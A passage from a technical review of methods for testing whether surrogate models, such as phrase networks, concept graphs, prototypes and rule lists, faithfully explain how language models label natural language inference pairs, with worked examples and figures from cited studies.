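Components can also depend on one another. Better phrases may make no difference while the phrase labels are poor, and good labels may be useless if the extraction step has already dropped the decisive phrase. Researchers should therefore test the second and third changes both separately and together, then start from the best version and undo them one at a time.

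Another check is to replace a component with a random one. When Wu and colleagues matched premise phrases with hypothesis phrases at random, the accuracy of a version that used whole-sentence information fell only from 84.5% to 82.5%, but its average phrase F score dropped from 56.0 to 38.2. Someone looking only at sentence labels would hardly have noticed that the model was comparing the wrong phrases. In the version limited to each phrase's own words, accuracy fell more, from 76.3% to 68.5%. If random matching barely lowers a surrogate's agreement with its target, the surrogate isn't comparing phrases, and its agreement cannot support the claim that the target compares them.

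Braun and Kunz point out that their explanatory hypothesis allows many different networks, and a full test would require building all the viable ones. Without a stopping rule, researchers could blame every failure on the implementation. They could decide in advance which replacements to try and how much agreement to require. A reasonable minimum is for the surrogate to predict the target model's labels better than the gold labels do, which none of the six surrogates based on Srikanth and Rudinger's atoms achieved.

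## Testing whether agreement reflects how the model decides

A surrogate could agree with its target model on 95% of pairs and still misrepresent how the target decides. With the sleeping man, for example, the surrogate may compare the verbs while the target reacts only to the word "sleeping". To find out, researchers have to change either the input or the target's internal state and see whether both systems respond the same way. Changing the input works with any model, but changing the internal state requires access to the target's weights.

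### Same answers, different evidence

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether language models that give the same answers also depend on the same parts of the input. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage to read. For every question they recorded a model's log-odds,

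ln [P(true) / P(false)],

which is positive when the model leans towards "true". They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the log-odds shifted. A large shift means that the answer depended on that sentence. For each of the 55 possible pairs of models they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for.

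The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds but only 0.451 for the shifts. Random variation explains little of the shortfall, since reruns of the same models gave a ceiling of at least 0.913 for the shifts. The median for the shifts was still 0.175 after Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's shifts among sentences with the same role and position, in questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Some of the 0.451 therefore reflects these shared features rather than the effects of individual sentences.

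These medians suggest that models often agree on an answer while relying on different evidence, but much of the 0.718 arises because each model's log-odds form two clusters, one for each correct answer. A line through two clusters fits well even if the numbers within each cluster are only loosely related. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found an r² for the log-odds of 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was "false". The shifts are differences, so the offset between the clusters mostly cancels out of them.

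The medians over all 55 pairs of models follow the same pattern.

| Questions | r² for log-odds | r² for shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly closes among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses among questions that both models get right. The last two rows are only a rough guide, because keeping only questions that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers r². Still, the high figure for predictions mostly reflects shared answers, just as an accurate classifier would agree with GPT-3.5 on most SNLI pairs however it worked.

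Pairs of models that agreed more on answers also tended to agree more on which sentences mattered (rank correlation 0.94 across 55 pairs). Agreement on answers may therefore be a reasonable way to choose among candidate surrogates, even though it overstates how good the best one is. But all of these surrogates are language models with similar designs and training. The correlation might not hold for a network with 25 phrase relations, which could reach high agreement on answers in a quite different way.

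Chlenski and colleagues also tested the models on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which has three rounds of increasing difficulty. Each pair has three log-odds, one for each label, so they used the RV coefficient, a version of r² that handles several numbers at once. Its magnitudes are not comparable with those of the BoolQ figures.

| ANLI round | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on which sentences mattered |
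|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 |

The ANLI gap has the same direction as the BoolQ gap, but only BoolQ was split by correct answer, so the ANLI gap may also shrink among items with the same correct answer. Hosted models also return probabilities only for the likeliest next words, and 13.5–51.0% of the label scores on ANLI were missing, depending on the model. Chlenski and colleagues replaced each missing score with a value slightly below the lowest observed score. When they tried a similar replacement on BoolQ, agreement between open and hosted models on the shifts fell from 0.404 to 0.165, so the ANLI figures that involve hosted models may be much too low.

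Another experiment kept 400 ANLI pairs unchanged and rewrote only the instructions. Clearer instructions made the models' predictions more alike, raising the average r² from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts caused by the new instructions had an average r² of only 0.092 between models, so one model's response to a rewording is a poor predictor of another's. A phrase network has no input for the instructions, so it cannot reproduce any of these shifts.

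### Changing one phrase at a time

The same idea can test a phrase network. SNLI's sentences are so short that removing a phrase often leaves a fragment, so replacing a phrase works better. With the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors," a researcher could edit the premise by changing "field" to "kitchen", which should change the label, or "dogs" to "poodles", which should not. For each edit, the researcher records whether the surrogate's label changes and whether the target model's does. The inserted-word tests of self-explanations use similar edits, but they compare the target's behavior with its own explanation instead of with a surrogate.

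Suppose a researcher makes 200 edits, with these invented results.

| | Target's label changes | Target's label stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's label changes | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Surrogate's label stays the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The two respond alike to 130 of the 200 edits, or 65%. By chance they would do so on 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 49% of them, so Cohen's kappa is

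(0.65 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.31.

The surrogate partly predicts which edits change the target's label. The target's label changed on 58% of the edits that changed the surrogate's label and on 25% of the others. The table also shows that the surrogate is too sensitive, since 50 edits changed only its label and 20 changed only the target's. It may be finding conflicts between phrases that the target treats as compatible.

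Accuracy can inflate this measure too. Suppose the correct label changes on half of the edits, and two unrelated systems each respond correctly to 90% of the edits, with independent mistakes. They would respond alike to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the edits, giving a kappa of 0.64, about twice the surrogate's. As on BoolQ, the remedy is to analyse the edits that change the correct label separately from those that do not. Within each group, the two unrelated systems would have a kappa of about 0.

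Edits are most informative when the explanatory hypothesis predicts a mistake. For example, the pair "A man is running near a dog" and "The dog is sitting" is neutral, and it stays neutral if "running" is changed to "sitting". A network that compares the verbs but ignores who is doing what detects a conflict before the edit and a match after it. If it also matches "dog" across the two sentences, its label changes from contradiction to entailment. A target model whose label changes in the same way is probably also comparing the verbs without their subjects, while one that labels both versions neutral is not, at least for this pair.

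Several precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Start from pairs that both systems label the same way, and record the new label as well as the fact of a change. Otherwise a change from neutral to entailment could count as matching a change from neutral to contradiction.
- Run the unedited prompts twice. A target that gives a different label on 5% of reruns will seem to respond to about 5% of harmless edits.
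- Shuffle the target's responses among edits to the same slot, as Chlenski and colleagues did with sentences. Whatever agreement survives comes from general facts, such as verbs mattering more than clothing, and not from the particular phrases.
- Run the same edits on a second language model to see how well an ordinary model predicts the target's responses.

The last comparison may be an easy test. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words from the BoolQ prompts instead of sentences, the median r² for the shifts fell from 0.451 to 0.168. The drop was just as large among open models, whose outputs did not vary between runs, so noise does not explain it. Two language models can apparently agree on which sentence matters without agreeing on which words in it matter.

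When a model's provider reveals probabilities, researchers can also compare how much each edit shifts them, so they can use edits that weaken a label without changing it. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't reveal probabilities. For such models, researchers can only observe whether the label changes.

### Sentences unlike those in SNLI

A surrogate can respond to edits just as its target does and still fail on unfamiliar sentences. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem in small language models they had trained. The first task was to close brackets of 20 types in the right order. The researchers simplified the attention mechanism that selects which earlier bracket to look at, then checked how often the simplified model's predictions matched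 the original's.

A simplified version of the model that kept only four dimensions of the attention mechanism's internal representation matched the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the simplified version kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the original needed only for unfamiliar patterns.

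Another simplified version, which put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, matched the original model on new patterns and did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied only this version would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

In the second task, models trained on Java predicted the next character of computer code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and this gap was widest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component lowered agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

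These models are tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified parts of them, whereas Braun and Kunz built separate networks. The risk seems at least as great for a separate network, because it shares no components with its target. It does not yet matter for Braun and Kunz's networks, since they already disagree with GPT-3.5 on SNLI. Even if a better surrogate matched GPT-3.5's labels on SNLI, that alone would be a poor guide to whether it would match them on other text.

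An NLI experiment shows how large the difference can be. For *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built a dataset called MoNLI by replacing one noun in SNLI sentences with a more general or more specific one. It has 1,476 pairs without negation and 1,202 in which the noun falls under "not". In one negated pair, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers." They tested BERT after training it on SNLI, and again after further training on some of the negated pairs. The test pairs and the further training pairs had no replaced nouns in common.

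| BERT's training | SNLI accuracy | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |
| SNLI, then negated pairs | 90.5% | – | 90.0% |

The first version apparently ignored "not". Braun and Kunz's combining rules would make the same mistake, because "plants" does not entail "flowers", so a good phrase network would have matched this version of BERT on nearly all the negated pairs. It would have failed to match the second version on these pairs, although both versions have almost the same accuracy on SNLI. Only 38 SNLI items have negation in both sentences, so testing on SNLI could hardly have revealed the difference.

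Researchers should therefore report label agreement on sentences chosen to differ from those used for fitting, such as negated pairs, longer texts and newly written items. If agreement drops, they can refit the surrogate's probabilities on some of the new sentences and test it on the rest. If agreement then recovers, that would mean the original probabilities were specific to SNLI and the explanatory hypothesis may still hold. If it stays low, either the hypothesis fails on such sentences or the network lacks the slots required for them.

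### Swapping internal states

Editing the input shows what a model responds to, but not whether it ever computes anything like a phrase relation. Researchers can examine the internals of an open model, but finding information there does not show that the model uses it. The open models that Chlenski and colleagues compared spread their attention over a prompt in very similar ways, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's shifts and about 20% of the variation in the size of those shifts.

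Geiger and colleagues therefore intervened in the model that they had trained on negated pairs. They started with a procedure that solves MoNLI in two steps. It finds the relation between the two nouns, then reverses it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT works this way, some part of its internal state should hold that relation, and replacing that part should have a predictable effect. The test has four steps.

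1. Run the model on a negated pair that goes from "trees" to "elms". The second noun is more specific, "not" reverses the relation, and the label is entailment.
2. Run the model on a pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", where the second noun is more general, and save the internal state at the chosen place.
3. Run the first pair again, but insert the saved state at that place.
4. Check the label. The model should now treat the second noun as more general, and after "not" this makes the label neutral.

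An *interchange intervention* takes the model's internal state at the place thought to hold a relation and replaces it with the state from another input. The explanatory hypothesis predicts a particular label for every swap, so the intervention tests more than whether the state matters. If the explanatory hypothesis predicts a different label but the label stays the same, either that place does not hold the relation or the model does not use it.

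Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places in BERT. A simple classifier could read the relation between the nouns from 34 of them, but this does not show where the model uses that relation. After trial swaps, they chose one place, in the third of BERT's 12 layers, and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of items. They then searched for groups of items within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 items would be less than one hundred-millionth.

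So the match was not an accident, but the largest group found covers only 3.7% of the 2,678 items and involves just 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. The search may have missed a larger group, and the model may store the relation in different places for different words. The result supports the two-step procedure for some families of nouns but doesn't show whether the model uses it for the rest.

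*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to Braun and Kunz's explanatory hypothesis because it tests whether a model computes relations between whole phrases. Its sentences come from templates, such as "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread," and a program based on natural logic labels them. On the test set, BERT got 88.5% right and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. For each kind of phrase, the experimenters took 1,000 items that the model had labeled correctly and swapped the state that might hold the relation between the premise phrase and the hypothesis phrase.

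BERT behaved as predicted on sizeable groups of items for almost every kind of phrase, while the groups for the LSTM were much smaller. For the objects of the two sentences, the location in BERT that best fit the prediction was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object. These results are good evidence that a neural network can compute phrase relations and use them to choose a label, but weak evidence that models do so without being taught, because Geiger and colleagues trained theirs to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases as well as the label for each sentence pair.

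Researchers cannot run this test on text-davinci-003 because its weights were never released. On a current open model, they could start with the pair "A man inspects a uniform" and "The man is sleeping," and replace the internal state that is supposed to hold the verb relation with the corresponding state from "A woman is napping" and "The woman is asleep." Under the combining rules, the label should change from contradiction to entailment. A control swap should use the state from another pair with conflicting verbs, and the label should then stay the same. If both swaps change the label, the inserted state probably disrupts the model more generally.

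### Why passing the test may prove little

The early experiments swapped states without transforming them. But a model may spread one piece of information over many numbers, so later methods learn a reversible transformation of the state that gathers the supposed variable into a few numbers. They swap those numbers and then reverse the transformation. The transformation is usually linear and in effect only rotates the state.

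Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction the test can't show which procedure a network uses. If any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any procedure that solves it. Two of these assumptions are that the network's layers lose no information about the input and that every possible output can be reached from some internal state. A sufficiently flexible transformation can then compute the procedure's variable from the state and produce a new state that leads to the required answer, which means the reasoning happens in the transformation, using information the network only carries.

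Sutter and colleagues observed this in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". They tested whether Pythia language models first work out the order in which the names occur. With flexible transformations, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

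The proof shows that a suitable transformation exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. However, the experiments with random models were scored on swaps held out from the fitting, so the problem is more than theoretical. It largely doesn't affect the older NLI results, which were obtained without a transformation, but tests of that kind miss any relation that a model stores in a more complicated form. There is no accepted rule for how flexible a transformation may be. A sensible precaution is to fix its form in advance and repeat the test on a copy of the model with random weights. If the copy scores nearly as well, the score is not evidence about what the model has learned.

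A model may have more than one mechanism for a single task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for *circuits* in GPT-2, meaning small sets of internal connections that can still do a task when all the others are switched off. On the same kind of task with two names, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit, which is close to the overlap expected by chance.

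Switching off only the connections in the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, about the rate for guessing between two names. A researcher who had found only that circuit could easily have mistaken it for the sole mechanism behind the behavior. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task.

Whether two models appear to share a circuit can also depend partly on how the circuits are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in models they had trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Two models overlapped heavily in their ten top-scoring attention heads, the components that move information between words. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random, and groups of connections sometimes overlapped hardly more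 than random groups would.

These findings weaken claims about particular components more than they weaken an explanatory hypothesis. Under Braun and Kunz's hypothesis, the model labels pairs of phrases and combines the labels, and two circuits that share no connections could both do that. A rival account that passes the same test would be a more serious problem. If a swap meant to transfer the verb relation also transfers the word "sleeping", the phrase and cue accounts may both predict the new label. Researchers should therefore run swaps for the rival accounts too, with the same number of places and the same kind of transformation, and give most weight to swaps for which the accounts predict different labels.

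### One explanatory hypothesis, many networks

A hypothesis stated in words can also be turned into more than one surrogate. Braun and Kunz built two networks from the same sentence about comparing phrases, and one agreed with GPT-3.5 about ten percentage points more often than the other. Even with their five slots and combining rules fixed, each of the 25 phrase relations can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible networks. Many would be fair readings of the sentence, though many others would be implausible. High agreement for one network therefore supports that network, and low agreement counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that other fair readings would do no better.

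One can avoid testing every network by looking for predictions that they all share. With the combining rules, one contradictory pair of phrases is enough, so adding a phrase to a hypothesis can never remove a contradiction. This follows from the rules alone, whatever the phrase vectors or fitted probabilities are, provided that empty slots are skipped. Consider the premise "A man is eating in a kitchen":

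| Hypothesis | Correct label | Combining rules |
|---|---|---|
| The man is not eating. | contradiction | contradiction |
| The man is not eating in a garden. | entailment | contradiction |

The second hypothesis is true because the man is in a kitchen. Any network that treats "eating" and "not eating" as contradictory phrases must label it incorrectly. If the target model reliably labels such pairs correctly, that is evidence against all such networks. One could consistently treat "not eating in a garden" as a single phrase, but this would move most of the reasoning into one unexplained comparison, so the hypothesis about the model would explain much less.

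Conversely, different explanations can lead to the same labels. A model that compares phrases and a model that checks each part of the hypothesis against the whole premise will agree on most simple pairs. Researchers can tell such explanations apart only by finding inputs or swaps on which they differ, unless they plant a known method in a model and check whether the tests recover it.

### How much error a surrogate may have

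Even a surrogate that passes all these tests will be wrong about some decisions, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. As Braun and Kunz summarise the dispute, Rudin (2019) argues that people should not rely on surrogates for high-stakes decisions and should instead use models whose decision process they can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, think that an explanation's plausibility matters more than its faithfulness in some uses.

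To illustrate Rudin's objection, suppose a surrogate gives the target's label on 90% of pairs, and its reason is correct on 80% of those. Its explanation is right for 72% of all decisions. On 10% the labels differ, so a user who compares them knows to ignore the explanation. On the remaining 18% the labels match but the reason is wrong, and the user cannot distinguish these cases from the 72% with correct explanations.

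Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree helps only if researchers can tell where a surrogate is more or less faithful. Chlenski and colleagues show that this is sometimes possible. They used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o's answers on BoolQ, and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer also most affected GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. For the same top third, a randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question 63%. The ranking uses only Qwen, so a user could apply it without any further access to GPT-4o. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict where the two models would match.

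The method worked much better when Qwen answered "true" than when it answered "false". A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, and removing sentences cannot reveal that. The neutral label in NLI also depends on missing information, so a surrogate's explanations may be hardest to check for that label. GPT-3.5 also differed from the gold labels most often there.

The results on errors support Rudin's view. Across six hosted models, when a model answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two relied most on the same sentence 66–80% of the time within Qwen's top third. When Qwen answered correctly, the figure was 40–49%. A surrogate that does not share a mistake is thus little help in explaining its cause, and mistakes are what people most need to understand when a decision affects someone's life.

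For such decisions, a readable model seems the better choice wherever one performs well enough. The loss in performance can be small on SNLI, where Stacey and colleagues' rule-based model came within half a point of BERT, although its judgment of each piece is still opaque. Rudin's alternative does not help someone who wants to know how an existing language model labels sentence pairs, because it replaces the model they want to study. An imperfect surrogate is acceptable for that purpose if its users know how often, and on which kinds of sentences, it responds to changes as the target does.

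## Choosing another kind of global surrogate

Braun and Kunz chose the variables and arrows of their phrase network by hand and fitted only the probabilities. Other researchers leave more of the design to an algorithm or to the language model itself. The studies described below tested their surrogates on tasks such as classifying film reviews, diagnosing patients or choosing between two drugs, but none used NLI. NLI is harder for most of these designs because the label depends on how two sentences relate rather than on what either one contains.

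All of these surrogates explain decisions that a language model makes without them. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Bayesian networks to make the decisions.

### A graph of concepts that the model names

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) automate almost the whole design. In their surrogate, the text determines the states of a few concepts, which in turn determine the label. As in the phrase network, no arrow leads directly from the text to the label. They built such graphs in four steps for three target models.

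1. *Replace the gold labels.* The target model labels every text, and all later steps use its labels.
2. *Find the concepts.* The target model sees small batches of labeled texts and names concepts that distinguish the labels. For patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza, it named symptoms such as fever and light sensitivity. It then marks which labels each concept supports in each text. For example, a headache might support both migraine and sinusitis. A program drops concepts that seldom favor some labels over others and keeps at most five.
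3. *Fill the gaps with edited texts.* Ordinary texts contain few of the possible combinations of concepts, so the model rewrites each text in a chain of small edits. "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" might become "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The model marks the concepts again, and the program keeps the new text only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did.
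4. *Find the graph.* An algorithm called σ-CG uses the statistical dependencies in the expanded data to work out which concepts influence one another and which influence the label directly. Unlike a Bayesian network, the graph may contain loops.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested each graph by predicting the target model's label from the concepts that point directly to it. They compared the accuracy with the average accuracy for other sets of concepts, which is the second number in each cell.

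| Target model | Diagnosis | Sentiment of film reviews | Choosing the better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.62 |
| Random guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The graph's concepts did better every time, but only by 2 to 8 points, and the comparison is lenient. The other sets include single concepts, and one symptom is rarely enough to tell three diseases apart. The comparison also leaves out any set that contains all of the graph's concepts plus some others. A stricter test would add the remaining concepts to the graph's and check that accuracy does not rise. If the graph is right, the remaining concepts affect the label only through the concepts that point to it, so adding them should not help.

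The main weakness is that the target model annotates itself. It names the concepts, marks them, writes the edited texts and judges the edits, and the accuracies in the table come from this expanded data. Its marks also record which labels a concept supports, so they already contain part of the decision. As with the atom labels, a model could mark concepts in a way that fits its labels even if it didn't use those concepts to choose the labels. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the self-annotation may propagate, and suggest human audits or a comparison of several models.

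### What the method would need for sentence pairs

The task most like NLI in this study was choosing the better of two answers to a question. The questions ranged from nutrition to programming, and a single graph could not cover them all, so the researchers built a separate graph for each question. SNLI's topics vary just as much, but a separate graph for each sentence pair would not be a global surrogate. Researchers would have to change the method in several ways to get one graph for the whole task.

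- *Ask for relations, not topics.* A model that sees batches of SNLI pairs might well name "sleeping" as a concept, since it helps to distinguish the labels. The prompt should ask for relations between the sentences, such as whether the two actions can happen at once or whether the hypothesis adds a detail.
- *Include the rival accounts.* A program can record cue words, word overlap and verb frequency without asking the model. An arrow from cue words to the label would then reveal a shortcut that might otherwise hide inside a concept.
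- *Edit one relation at a time.* With the premise "A man inspects a uniform," changing the hypothesis from "The man is sleeping" to "The man is looking at clothes" changes the relation between the actions but not the one between the subjects.
- *Check the marks independently.* People, or a different language model, should mark a sample of the pairs and judge a sample of the edits.
- *Test on human-written pairs.* Hypotheses written by language models contain strong cues, so good results on edited pairs alone would mean little.

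The original method makes 11 rounds of edits for each concept, so with five concepts, 1,000 sentence pairs could produce up to 55,000 new pairs. Each new pair takes at least one call to write and another to mark. The full 55,000 would need at least 110,000 calls, which is feasible for sentences this short.

### Prototypes

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, explain a label by comparing each sentence of a text with *prototypes*, which are typical examples found by clustering the training sentences. Their surrogate, ProtoSurE, multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight for the label and adds up the results. In one hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. That prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add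 0.70 and 0.45, bringing the positive score to 2.02. The negative score is 0.45.

ProtoSurE gave the same label as the target model on 89.6% of texts, averaged over four open models and four datasets. It needs little data. For Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, agreement was 96.5% with 128 training examples and 98.4% with 1,024. But these figures are not compared with those of an ordinary classifier, which would probably also agree with a language model about most hotel reviews. Some versions used up to 4,000 prototypes, which is too many for a person to read.

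Four sentence pairs are enough to show that ProtoSurE could not represent NLI without changes, because it scores each sentence separately and then adds the scores.

| Premise | "The man is sleeping." | "The man is awake." |
|---|---|---|
| A man inspects a uniform. | contradiction | entailment |
| A man is napping. | entailment | contradiction |

Let f₁ and f₂ measure how much the two premises favor contradiction over entailment, and let g₁ and g₂ measure the same for the two hypotheses. The contradictions require f₁ + g₁ > 0 and f₂ + g₂ > 0, so the four numbers must sum to more than 0. The entailments require f₁ + g₂ < 0 and f₂ + g₁ < 0, so their sum must be less than 0. No choice of prototypes and weights can satisfy both conditions. A prototype model for NLI would therefore need prototypes of phrase pairs or sentence pairs, such as "two actions that one person cannot do at once".

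### Rules about words

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, build a global surrogate out of local explanations. They score the words in each text with a local method such as LIME, average the scores, and pick the most influential words for each label. They then train a decision tree to predict the target model's label from the presence or absence of these words and of short sequences of them. Finally, they convert the tree into an ordered list of rules, in which each rule applies only if no earlier one did.

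Agiollo and colleagues built rule lists to imitate BERT, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, after training it separately for each of nine datasets. The best lists agreed with BERT on 94.0% of YouTube comments in a spam test, but on only 76.8% of tweets about the 2016 US election and 62.6% of tweets about Hurricane Sandy. Lists with higher agreement could also be much harder to read. For the election tweets, the best list had 369 rules with an average of 18 conditions each, while a list of 16 rules with about four conditions each still reached 70.5% agreement.

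The result also depends on the local method used to choose the words. With 50 words per label, the rules for YouTube comments matched BERT 88.0% of the time when the words came from LIME and 43.2% when they came from SHAP, another popular method. Agiollo and colleagues compared seven local methods and found that most pairs barely agreed on which words mattered, even on simple tasks.

For NLI, the program would have to record which sentence each word came from. A list of rules could then easily express a cue, such as "if the hypothesis contains 'sleeping', answer contradiction". It would express phrase comparison poorly, because each pair of verbs, such as "inspects" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis, would need its own rule. A thousand verbs form a million such pairs.

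### Weighted sums

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The surrogate is a logistic regression,

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is how many levels option A is above option B on attribute i, and βᵢ is that attribute's fitted weight. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.7, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, the log-odds are 0.5. The surrogate then predicts A with probability 0.62 and gives efficacy as the reason.

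Across three themes and eight model settings, the surrogate predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. This may be close to the limit, because two answers to the same problem agreed only about 73% of the time when the researchers reordered the prompt or sampled again. With that level of agreement, the earlier bound implies that a surrogate that gives each problem one answer could match at most about 86% of the answers.

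The attribute the models named as most important matched the surrogate's top attribute only 61.0% of the time. To find out which was right, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt in 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the surrogate's attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. This is good evidence that a simple surrogate can sometimes identify the cause of a decision better than the model's self-explanation does, at least when the prompt lists all the relevant attributes.

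Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, also choose the variables and the formula in advance. In one experiment, they asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients. They then fitted a surrogate to each model's answers, using the form of a 2009 medical equation that multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that medicine has since rejected. The fitted factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This one number measures how much a model adjusts its estimates for Black patients, and it is easy to interpret because race varied independently of the other inputs. The average estimates from GPT-4 and its surrogate were close, at 111.7 and 111.0, but this is weak evidence that they agree on individual patients, since this kind of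 regression nearly guarantees similar averages on the data used to fit it.

An additive surrogate could help compare the rival accounts. Each account would supply one variable, such as the strength of the cues in the hypothesis, the amount of word overlap, the difference in verb frequency, or the label from phrase comparison. The fitted weights would show how much each variable adds to the others. On ordinary SNLI pairs, these variables often point to the same label, which makes their separate weights unreliable. The data should therefore include many pairs for which the accounts predict different labels.

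### Arguments among hidden states

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, build a surrogate from the target model's internal states. The model reads a claim and has to answer "True" or "False". At each layer, for the last five or six tokens of the prompt, they convert the internal state into probabilities for the two answers. Each state then counts as an argument for or against the claim, with a strength between −1 and 1. Fixed arrows connect the arguments from left to right within a layer and then from lower layers to higher ones. If the arguments that point to a state have a total strength of E, and its own initial strength is τ, its final strength is

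tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh|E|).

The strength stays at τ when E is 0, but the incoming arguments override τ when E is large. The last argument in the top layer gives the surrogate's answer.

This method needs no training. It matched the target's answers 83.6% of the time for Llama-8B, 92.4% for Mistral-7B and 96.6% for Llama-13B. However, averaging the initial strengths gave 80.0%, 90.8% and 90.0%, so the debate structure accounts for little of the agreement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage in faithfulness over simpler ones, such as reading a single internal state. High agreement is also less surprising than it would be for a phrase network, because the surrogate reads states the model computed on the way to its answer.

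The method handles only two answers, so for NLI one could ask whether a pair is an entailment or not. The result might show the layer at which the model begins to favor an answer. It would not show whether the model compared "inspects" with "sleeping", because the arguments stand for positions in the prompt, not relations between phrases.

### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows how the target model decides, so one way to check a surrogate method is to plant a behavior. Researchers make a model follow a rule they have chosen, apply the method without giving it the rule, and see whether the method finds the rule.

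*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) compares three methods in this way, using topics related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features, which shows which features matter but does not state a rule. Rule extraction produces rules but lacks SHAP's guarantees about how credit is divided. A new method, RuleSHAP, combines the two by using SHAP scores from the whole dataset to decide which rules to generate and which to keep. Treating every word as a feature would create too many combinations, so the study first converts topics and outputs into ordered scales. The methods can therefore find a planted behavior only if the scales can express it, just as a phrase network can find only what its slots record.

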